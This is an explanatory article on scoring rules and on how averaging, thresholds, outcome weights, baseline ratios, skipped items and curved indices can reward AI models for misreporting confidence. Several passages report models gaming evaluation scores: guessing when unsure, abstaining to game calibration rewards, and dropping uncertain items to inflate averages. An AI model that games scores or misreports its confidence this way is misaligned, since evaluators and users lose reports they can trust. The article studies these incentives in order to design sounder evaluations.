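# When combining evaluation scores rewards misreporting: means, medians, win rates, leaderboards and training rewards

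## Reports, scores and the incentive to be honest

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the outcome that followed, and returns a number. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method to judge weather forecasts, and developers of language models now use the same formulas to test and train their systems. Under a well-chosen rule, a forecaster who wants the best score can do no better than to state the probability she really believes.

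Evaluators usually combine the scores from many questions by averaging them, taking a median, counting wins against a rival or naming the top system on a leaderboard. Combining scores can remove the incentive to be honest, even when the scoring rule for each question rewards honesty. The best strategy may then be to exaggerate one's forecasts or shade them toward the middle.

An *item* is one question or test case that receives its own score. A model's *report* is the probability it outputs for an item, and its *belief* is the probability that its own information supports. For example, if everything in the model's training and prompt adds up to a 70% chance of rain, its belief is 0.7, whatever probability it outputs. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the model has a mental life. The *aggregate* is the single number or rank that an evaluator computes from many item scores.

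### The Brier score and the log score

Two formulas do most of the work in this field. Write r for the report on a yes-or-no item, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (r − y)²

Lower is better, and the range runs from 0 to 1. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to whatever happened:

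log score = ln r if the event happened, ln(1 − r) if it did not

Higher scores are better here, and the best possible score is 0. Reporting a probability of 0 for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and the average stays at minus infinity however good the later scores are.

Now take a model with belief 0.7. By its own lights the event happens seven times in ten, so a report of r has an expected Brier score of

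0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = r² − 1.4r + 0.7

The expected loss is smallest at r = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the general result that missing the true probability by e adds exactly e² to the expected loss, whatever the true probability is. Missing by 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01. Because the penalty is so small near the honest value, even a weak incentive from another source can shift the best report.

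A score is *proper* if, whatever a forecaster believes, no other report has a better expected score than reporting that belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected reward of a forecaster who reports P and believes Q. A score is then proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. They trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to Good in 1952.

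The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Two simpler scores show what it looks like to fall short. The zero-one score gives a point if the outcome that the report called more likely is the one that happens. The linear score pays out the probability that the report gave to what happened, which sounds fair enough. For a belief of 0.7 the expected values are:

| Report | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Zero-one (higher is better) | Linear (higher is better) |
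|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 gets the best expected zero-one score by reporting 0.7, but any other report above 0.5 does equally well. The zero-one score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The linear score is improper because her best report is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if her belief were 0.51.

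The practical case for propriety is that it helps an evaluator interpret a good score. Merkle and Steyvers argue in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that if a forecaster can improve her results by adjusting forecasts to suit the metric, nobody can tell when she is being truthful and when she is exploiting the metric. Two proper scores can still rank forecasters differently, because both make honesty the best strategy but they penalize mistakes differently. When Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events, the person in third place on the Brier score came last on the log score because of some extreme forecasts that turned out wrong.

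### Right-or-wrong grading

The incentive to report honestly can fail because the item score is improper, or because the evaluator combines or uses proper item scores in a way that rewards misreporting. Most of the public argument about incentives in language models concerns improper item scores, usually the ordinary exam scheme that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

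Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading can reward guessing over admitting doubt. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under any such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer. So if Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and Model B is the same except that it always guesses, Model B gets the higher score.

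This is the zero-one score, which is proper as long as the model must name an answer. If "I don't know" is also allowed, it is the honest report for a model with only a hunch, but presenting the hunch as an answer has a higher expected score.

The effect is large on real tests. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

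The standard fix is to penalize errors, as some school exams have done for decades. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t. With a penalty of 3 points, answering is therefore worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Similar penalties are now used in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) says it is common to give a positive reward for a correct answer, a neutral one for an abstention and a fixed negative one for an error.

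Some newer benchmarks score wrong answers below abstentions, but the practice has not spread far. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 survey of ten influential benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave a little. Later that year Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, released AA-Omniscience, whose main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize refusals. The October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps that rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents before answering, deducts four points per error, so answering improves the expected score only when the system is more than 80% confident. Yet *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), from September, examined four dominant benchmarks and found that none rewards abstention.

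### When a sound score goes to a bad use

An evaluator who has fixed all this and scores every item with a strictly proper rule can still reward dishonest reports. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who can earn a bonus. Honest reporting is her best strategy if the bonus is proportional to her Brier score, but not if she gets the bonus only when her score passes some threshold.

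A single item is enough to see why. Suppose the forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, and she gets the bonus if her Brier score is below 0.05. If she reports 0.7, she scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so she never gets the bonus. If she reports 0.8, she scores 0.04 if the event happens and gets the bonus. This worsens her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22 but raises her expected pay from nothing to 70% of the bonus. The incentive to misreport comes from the threshold, since the Brier score itself is still proper.

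A similar problem can arise in a benchmark that penalizes errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a composite index that includes two separate scores from AA-Omniscience, accuracy (weighted 10%) and one minus the hallucination rate (weighted 5%). The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of items the model did not get right. Because that ratio covers the whole test, the value of a guess depends on how the model did on all the other items and can't be worked out from the grading of a single question. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate, replacing one more "I don't know" with a guess raises the expected total only if the guess is more than about 67% likely to be right. With 20% accuracy and the same hallucination rate, the break-even point falls to about 43%.

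### Misreporting without intention

A *misreport* is a report that differs from the belief because the difference raises the reward. For a trained model, the term describes the result of a selection process, though it may be an accusation when applied to a human forecaster.

Scores shape a model at several stages. Kalai and colleagues write in their *Nature* article that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development". In reinforcement learning, each update adjusts the model's internal weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. During a long run, the developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best results. Before and after the run, they choose among variants with different data, architectures or prompts, usually by benchmark score. If two checkpoints hold the same information and one reports slightly bolder numbers,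 an aggregate that favours boldness will score that one higher, and the developers will keep it. This can happen whether or not the model has any information about how the aggregate works.

They also ran an experiment in which four frontier models answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in every model. For xAI's Grok 4, accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36, while a score that deducted one point per error rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even if it didn't want a model that guesses when unsure.

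Direct training changes behaviour faster. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely abstained even on questions it got wrong, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for an error. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a harder science test. This reward favours abstaining too strongly, because admitting uncertainty always earns 1 and no answer can score higher. According to the paper, the model still answered some questions because training made the smallest change to its old behaviour that would raise the reward. A trained model may therefore stop short of the report that its reward favours most.

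A model that states confidence in its own answers can influence the outcome as well as the forecast. If it deliberately gives a useless answer and states a confidence near zero, its forecast is very accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models drifted toward this behavior, mostly by abstaining on questions where the grader counted an abstention as wrong. Models trained with a log-based reward designed to remove the incentive did not.

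### Ignorance and ordinary miscalibration

Many bad forecasts are honest. If a model has no information about an item and reports a probability of 0.5, its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, but the report is honest because it matches the model's belief. The forecast would improve with more information, but not with a better way of combining scores.

Miscalibration is different from misreporting. A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but not very useful. Models can be miscalibrated even when the scoring doesn't reward it. They may have picked up a confident tone from their training text, or their training may have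 covered too few cases of some kind. Further training on a strictly proper score should tend to shrink such errors, whereas further training on an aggregate that rewards a misreport tends to preserve or enlarge it.

If a model reports 0.9 on a batch of items and the event happens on 70% of them, it may have learned from bad sources, have a habit of overstatement, or have come through a process that rewarded overstatement. These causes can produce identical reports, so telling them apart takes a test that changes the reward or the stated rules without changing the model's knowledge. The SimpleQA comparison is a partial example. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, its non-answers dropped from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. The original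 accuracy gap between the two models had come from a difference in willingness to guess.

Once every item has a sound score, an evaluator still has to decide how to combine and use the scores. She can weight some items more heavily than others, transform the average into a more readable figure, or summarize the scores with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ones. She can also compare a model with its rivals item by item and count the wins, rank the whole field and name a winner, or feed the scores back into training as a reward. A plain average over a fixed set of items preserves the incentive to be honest, because each report affects only its own term in the sum. Each of the other options needs to be checked separately.

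## Averaging the scores, and weights that undo the guarantee

The guarantee for a plain average has a short proof. Suppose a test has n items. On item i the model has belief pᵢ and reports rᵢ, the outcome is yᵢ, and a proper score Sᵢ(rᵢ, yᵢ) counts with a weight wᵢ that is zero or more. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

E[w₁S₁(r₁, y₁) + … + wₙSₙ(rₙ, yₙ)] = w₁E[S₁(r₁, y₁)] + … + wₙE[Sₙ(rₙ, yₙ)]

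On the right-hand side, each report appears in only one term. Since Sᵢ is proper, that term is best when rᵢ = pᵢ, and multiplying it by a fixed positive number doesn't change that. So honest reports on every item give the best expected total, and also the best expected average, since the average is just the total divided by n.

The items need not be independent. Two questions might always resolve the same way, such as whether a hurricane will reach a town and whether the town's airport will close. If the model's belief is 0.7 on both and it reports 0.7 twice, its two Brier scores add up to 0.18 with probability 0.7 and to 0.98 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.42. The average is also 0.42 for two unrelated questions with the same beliefs. Correlation makes the total more volatile but doesn't change its expected value, so the best report stays the same.

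Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, state the result for several scores applied to one forecast, where the scores can be of different kinds and in different units. In their setting, the total is strictly proper if at least one strictly proper score has a positive weight. A test with a separate report for each item needs a positive weight on every item, because the model can report anything on an item with zero weight without changing its total.

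The proof has three premises. The evaluator must fix the weights before the reports and outcomes are known, the set of items must stay the same whatever the model does, and the model's reward must be the expected total itself. The weather forecaster's bonus for passing a threshold violates the third premise, as do medians, win counts and prizes for first place. The first two can fail even when the evaluator only takes an average.

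### Weights that depend on the outcome

A bank testing a fraud detector might count errors on fraudulent payments five times, because a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm. The weight on an item then depends on how the item turned out. Write w₁ for the weight if the event happens, w₀ for the weight if it does not, and L(r, y) for a strictly proper loss such as the Brier score. For a model with belief p, the expected loss from reporting r is

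p·w₁·L(r, 1) + (1 − p)·w₀·L(r, 0)

Divide this by p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀. That quantity doesn't contain r, so the division leaves the best report unchanged, and what remains is q·L(r, 1) + (1 − q)·L(r, 0), where

q = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

This is the expected loss of a forecaster whose belief is q. Because L is strictly proper, the best report is q, which differs from p whenever the two weights differ and the model has any doubt. The *effective target* of a scoring scheme is the report it rewards for a given belief, which here is q.

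The formula is easier to use in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With outcome weights, the odds of the best report are the odds of the belief multiplied by w₁/w₀. At the bank, the best report is 0.05 for a belief of 0.01, 0.36 for a belief of 0.1 and 0.83 for a belief of 0.5. The log score gives the same best reports as the Brier score. A bigger test doesn't remove the distortion, because it applies to each payment separately. A larger sample only measures the distorted average more precisely.

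Balancing a test set by outcome has the same effect. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and the bank keeps every fraud but only one legitimate payment in 99, so that half of the test items are frauds. Each fraud now has 99 times the weight of a legitimate payment, and a payment with a 0.01 probability of fraud has an effective target of 0.5. Reporting 0.5 isn't dishonest, because it is the right probability for an item drawn from that test set, but it is far too high for the payments the bank will actually process.

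To account for unequal costs without encouraging misreporting, the bank should score the probabilities with equal weights and use the costs when it decides whether to block a payment. If a missed fraud costs five times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, blocking is worthwhile whenever the honest probability of fraud is above one in six.

### Dividing each score by a baseline's

Evaluators have a decent reason to rescale items: the plain average, though proper, can give very little credit for skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who always reports these base rates has an average Brier score of 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but does no better than the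 base rate on the coin flips, scores about 0.125 overall. Another who reports the base rate on the rare events, but lowers the coin-flip score to 0.15, gets a better overall score of about 0.10.

The obvious remedy is to divide the model's score on each item by the score of some baseline, such as a market price, and then average the ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did as well as the baseline. But the baseline's score depends on the outcome. If the baseline reports b, its Brier score is (1 − b)² when the event happens and b² when it does not. Dividing by it is the same as using the weights w₁ = 1/(1 − b)² and w₀ = 1/b², and the effective target is

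q = p·b² / (p·b² + (1 − p)·(1 − b)²)

With a belief of 0.5 and a baseline report of 0.8, this comes to 0.32/0.34, or about 0.94. The expected results for three reports are:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.25 | 3.32 |
| 0.80 (copying the baseline) | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.94 (effective target) | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Judged by the model's own beliefs, the honest report is the most accurate of the three and the exaggerated one is the least accurate. Under the ratio, this order is reversed, and the honest report scores more than three times as bad as the baseline. This happens because the baseline's loss is only 0.04 when the event happens, and dividing by such a small number greatly inflates any loss the model has.

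The distortion always pushes the report toward the outcome the baseline favours. It multiplies the odds by (b/(1 − b))², which is 16 when b is 0.8. With that baseline, a model that believes 0.8 should report 0.98, and a model that thinks the event unlikely, with a belief of 0.3, should report 0.87. If the baseline is a market price of 0.99, the factor is close to 10,000. Only a baseline of 0.5 causes no distortion, because its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

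A version of this persists when researchers compare models across many data sets by dividing one model's score on each data set by another's and combining the ratios. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, simulated 100,000 test sets and compared the true forecast distribution with one that was too narrow. They scored both on the 99th percentile, the value that an outcome should exceed only 1% of the time. With four observations in each test set, the relative score made the overconfident forecast look about 7% better than the true one. The true forecast came out ahead with 28 observations per set, and led by about 6% with 100. The error depended on how many observations went into each score before the division, so having 100,000 short test sets didn't prevent it.

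### Skill scores and the order of division

Forecasters have used ratios of this kind for decades under the name of *skill scores*. The Brier skill score is

1 − (model's Brier score) / (reference forecast's Brier score)

so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who only matches the reference gets 0. The usual reference in meteorology is climatology, which means always reporting the long-run frequency of the event. An evaluator can compute the formula on each item and average the results, which gives a mean of ratios. Or she can average both sets of scores first and divide once at the end, which gives a ratio of means.

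Murphy compared these versions in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973) and found both improper. The item-by-item version could encourage considerable hedging, his term for any departure from the forecaster's true belief. The version computed on a whole collection generally encouraged only modest hedging, and less as the collection grew. He judged it approximately strictly proper for 100 forecasts or more.

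The weight formula shows why the second version improves. Suppose again that the baseline reports 0.8 on every item and the model's belief is always 0.5. In a ratio of means, the outcome of one item still affects the denominator, but the other items dilute its influence. If the outcomes are independent, the best report works out as follows:

| Items in the ratio | Best report, ratio of means | Best report, mean of ratios |
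|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.504 | 0.94 |

Independence between items matters a lot, because if they all resolve together, the denominator is either 0.04 or 0.64 no matter how many there are, and the best report stays at 0.94. A test with a thousand questions about the same election is closer to that case than its size suggests.

Gneiting and Raftery conclude that skill scores are usually improper even when the score inside them is proper. They accept Murphy's finding that the incentive to misreport becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but reject a 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper without qualification, because they say it relies on unjustified approximations. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), show that propriety depends on where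 the long-run frequency comes from. If it comes from other data, the denominator of the collective score can be a constant, and the skill score is then as proper as the Brier score. If the evaluator estimates it from the test items themselves, the denominator depends on the outcomes, and the skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large test.

A skill score of zero means only "as good as this particular reference", although part of the score's appeal is that zero seems to mean "no skill". Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over items can give every unskilled forecaster an expected score of zero. With a strictly proper score, if an event happens 30% of the time, someone who always reports 0.3 must get a better expected score than someone who always reports 0.6, although neither knows anything about the individual cases.

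### Scoring only the events that happened

Some items can also have zero weight. If an evaluator wants to know which model is best at foreseeing disasters, and so scores only the disasters, then w₀ = 0 and the effective target is 1 for any belief above zero. Similarly, if developers test a monitor for dangerous AI behavior only on confirmed incidents, the monitor can get a perfect score by flagging everything.

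Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). A forecaster whom the public judges only after catastrophes must choose between being accurate and looking good. Their examples include the seismologists an Italian court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

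They also ran a simulation in which nobody could doubt who the best forecaster was. Each outcome is the sum of a signal and some noise, and the noise accounts for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the signal and the size of the noise. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The extremist knows the signal but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over 10,000 cases, and then over only those cases with outcomes in the top 5%, the average losses were as follows (the log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column):

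| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all cases, the extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the top 5% of cases he beats her under both measures. This result depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the signal in the simulation was strong enough, the perfect forecaster won even on the selected cases, because she predicted most of the extremes.

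Lerch and colleagues explain the result with a general form of the weight formula, which Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011. If a forecaster believes the outcome y has density g(y), and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y), the best density for her to report is proportional to w(y)·g(y). If the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, her best report is what she would believe if she already knew the outcome was above the threshold.

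Selection can also make a good forecaster look biased. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, shows that an ideal forecast of the average outcome seems to underpredict when someone picks out only the observed extremes, because the forecast also averages over the milder outcomes that were left out. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, because a value as high as 2 usually owes a lot to unpredictable noise.

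This problem arises in the debate over whether AI can forecast extreme weather. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. They scored the same 2022 forecasts with different measures. When they scored only the heat, cold and wind records that occurred, HRES generally came first, in line with an earlier study that found AI models worse at forecasting records. When they used a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

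The reason is that HRES forecasts records much more often. For heat, it predicted about 1.5 records for each one that occurred, and 65% of its predicted records were false alarms. Aurora predicted 0.38 for each one that occurred, and 29% of those were false alarms. HRES missed 47% of the heat records and Aurora missed 73%. A score computed only on observed records penalises the misses but not the false alarms. HRES does well on it because it produces one possible course of the weather, extremes included, and not because anyone tuned it to exploit the score. Developers train AI models on losses that favour a forecast near the middle of the possibilities. But a developer who used the records-only score to choose between versions of an AI model would be selecting for more extreme forecasts, whether or not they were better.

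The weighted squared error is also asymmetric. If a forecast is one degree above the record threshold and the outcome is one degree below it, the penalty is three times as large as in the reverse case. A forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting the average she believes in, so the asymmetry doesn't reward misreporting. But it does affect how imperfect models rank, and Biegert and colleagues point out that it favors models trained on squared error. After they corrected each model's forecasts for miscalibration, HRES no longer consistently beat the AI models. They conclude that all four models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how often they forecast them.

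An evaluator who cares about extremes has a sound alternative if the models report full probability distributions. The continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for forecasts of a quantity, adds up Brier scores for the question "will the value be at most z?" over every threshold z. She can give more weight to the questions with high thresholds. The linearity proof still applies, because she fixes the weights in advance and counts every question whether the answer is yes or no. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the cut-off for the top 5%, Lerch and colleagues found average losses of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. But in further simulations, the weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was right. The evaluator can use weights to reflect what she cares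 about, but she shouldn't expect them to make a small test more informative.

A study that scores only observed extremes can at least say so. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) reports how an AI system performed on 120 extremes that occurred, and describes this as conditional verification that doesn't show whether the system can identify rare events in general. That description is fair, and it is a good reason not to choose a model by such a score.

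Language-model evaluators can make the same mistake when they report separate results for "hard" questions, such as those on which the crowd leaned the wrong way. A question with a crowd forecast of 0.8 enters that subset only if the event does not happen, so the best report on it is 0, whatever the model's own estimate. Selecting models on that subset therefore favors those that bet against the crowd. Dropping a model's worst scores, as some trimmed means do, also selects questions by outcome.

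### Letting the model skip items

So far the evaluator has chosen which items count. If the average instead covers only the items a model answers, the model can raise its score by skipping some items, even if every probability it states is honest.

An honest report with belief p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is greater than 0.16 when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model's average is 0.16, each item in that range is expected to make the average worse, so the model can improve its expected average by declining them all. Suppose a test has 90 items on which the model's belief is 0.9 and 70 on which it is 0.5. Answering everything gives an expected average of 0.16. Skipping the 70 uncertain items lowers it to 0.09, with no gain in knowledge.

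Once the average has dropped to 0.09, any item with a belief between 0.1 and 0.9 would raise it, so a model with a wider spread of beliefs should skip those items too. Repeating this leaves the model answering only the items it is surest of. Adding more items to the test makes the problem worse, if anything, because the model has more near-certainties to choose from.

This can happen by accident when a test script discards refusals and unreadable answers before averaging, which rewards a model that tends to refuse or ramble when it is unsure. Gneiting and Raftery say the standard practice is to average over a fixed set of forecast situations, and warn that comparing scores from different sets mixes up the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions.

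Comparing the model with a crowd forecast helps only partly, because a model judged by its average gain over the items it answers should still skip every item on which it roughly agrees with the crowd. If the crowd reports c and the model believes p, an honest report should beat the crowd's Brier score by (p − c)², since missing the true probability by e adds e² to the expected score. This gain is never negative, but it is small when p and c are close. Correcting a forecast of a dam failure from 3% to nearly zero gains only about 0.0009. The correction may matter a lot to the people living below the dam, yet it would lower the average of any forecaster who usually gains more than that.

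An evaluator can fix this by averaging over the full list of items, including skipped ones. It can treat a skipped item as a report of 0.5, which gets a penalty of 0.25, or fill the gap with the crowd's forecast, c. Under either rule, an honest answer is expected to do at least as well as skipping. Under the first, an honest report of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Under the second, its expected penalty is lower than that of skipping by (p − c)².

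Lerch and colleagues say that sorting cases by the forecast, unlike sorting them by the outcome, is a sound way to check calibration. That is true for diagnosis, but sorting by the forecast is not a safe way to decide which items earn a reward. If only reports above 0.5 count toward an average Brier score, a model with a belief of 0.6 can report 0.49 and keep an expected loss of 0.24 out of its average.

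### Scaling that keeps the guarantee

Subtracting a baseline score adjusts for the difficulty of the questions without the side effects of dividing by it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes this adjustment for ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasters. For questions taken from prediction markets, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the model's Brier score and then adds back a constant. The market's score depends on the outcome, but the model's report can't change that score unless it influences the price. Lower scores are better, and in the earlier example, with a belief of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.8, an honest report gives an expected difference of −0.09, compared with about +0.10 for a report of 0.94.

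If two models answer the same questions, subtraction takes the same amount off both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it doesn't make rare events count for more. An evaluator who wants to change the balance needs weights, which are safe as long as she assigns them to the items in advance. In the example with 50 coin flips and 50 rare events, she could divide every coin-flip score by 0.25 and every rare-event score by 0.0475, whatever happens. The forecaster who is perfect on rare events now gets 0.5 overall, and the one who is good at coin flips gets 0.8. This reverses their order, and honest reporting is still the best policy for both.

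She can do the same for individual items when the baseline gives each one its own probability, b. She divides by the Brier score the baseline would get on average if b were correct, b(1 − b), rather than the score it actually got. For a baseline report of 0.8, the divisor is 0.16 whichever way the item resolves, so a model with belief 0.5 should report 0.5.

Large weights can make the ranking depend on luck. When someone always reports 5% on the rare events, each one that happens adds 19 to the rescaled total, while each one that doesn't adds about 0.05. Only two or three are expected to happen among 50 items, so one more or one fewer can change the ranking. The opposite mistake is to leave quantities on very different scales unadjusted. Pic and colleagues warn that some scores then depend mostly on the items with the largest scale, so a plain average of errors in forecast sales may reflect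 little besides the bestsellers.

Past data are a good source of scaling factors because neither the model's reports on the test nor the test outcomes can affect them. A factor computed from the test results lacks this protection, and training methods that divide rewards by their observed spread raise the same concern. Corani and colleagues tried three factors on records of intermittent demand, including 30,490 daily sales series from the M5 forecasting competition. They divided each series' score by the average change from one period to the next, the average level of demand, or the score of a simple reference forecast, each computed only from the training period. The choice of factor made little difference. In a comparison of two standard statistical models at the high percentiles, where a wrong choice was most likely, the average scaled score picked the same model under all three factors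 and at every test length. They still advise checking a result with at least two factors, because dividing by the average change can inflate the influence of products that hardly ever sell.

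## Publishing a transformed average

Even a sound average can be hard to interpret. Few people could say whether a mean Brier score of 0.086 is impressive, or whether 0.103 is much worse. Evaluators therefore often convert the mean to a scale that is easier to understand. This does no harm if the conversion only multiplies the mean by a positive constant and adds another constant, as in going from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Such a conversion is called *affine*, and its graph is a straight line. The expected value of the converted score is then the conversion of the expected score, so the same reports remain best. Curved conversions lack this property. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) proves that transforming the value of a proper score keeps it proper only if the transformation is affine and increasing.

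### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, met this problem when it changed the benchmark's headline number. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, defined the new measure as

Brier Index = (1 − √(mean Brier score)) × 100%

A perfect forecaster gets 100% on the index, someone who always reports 0.5 gets 50%, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 0%. At the time, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments) had a mean Brier score of 0.086, which converts to an index of 70.6%. The best AI systems had a mean Brier score of 0.103, or 67.9% on the index.

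The original post called the index strictly proper because it is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score, meaning that a better Brier score always gives a better index. A reader commented that this isn't enough, and that for a single question the index is based on the absolute error, which is not a proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026, thanking two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, for finding the mistake.

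With one item, the square root cancels the square, so the index is 1 − |r − y|, the improper linear score. A model whose belief is 0.7 can raise its expected index from 58% to 70% by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

The institute couldn't have kept all three of its reference points on an affine scale. The formula 100 − 200 × (mean Brier score) is proper and gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always reporting 0.5, but it gives the worst possible forecaster −100.

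### Why more items shrink the distortion

On a longer test, the mean Brier score B depends less on luck. Write μ for its expected value and g for the conversion. If B usually lands close to μ, a second-order expansion gives

E[g(B)] ≈ g(μ) + ½ g″(μ) · Var(B)

Here g″ measures the curvature of g. It is positive if the graph bends upward (*convex*) and negative if it bends downward (*concave*). Honest reports give the best possible g(μ), but when g is convex, the other term rewards variance. The Brier Index is convex. A model with a mean Brier score of 0.09 has an index of 70%. If luck improves the score by 0.04, the index rises by 7.6 points, but if luck worsens it by 0.04, the index falls by only 6.1 points.

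Suppose the model has the same belief p on N independent items and reports r = p + e on each. Then

μ = p(1 − p) + e²

Var(B) = p(1 − p)(2r − 1)² / N

The variance is zero for a report of 0.5, which scores 0.25 whatever happens, and it grows as the report moves toward 0 or 1. A model can therefore add variance by exaggerating. The price is the e² in the expected score, which stays the same however long the test is, while the variance shrinks as 1/N. Balancing the two for the Brier Index gives a best report of roughly

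p + (p − ½)/N

The exact results for a belief of 0.7 are:

| Independent items | Best report | Gain in expected index over honesty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
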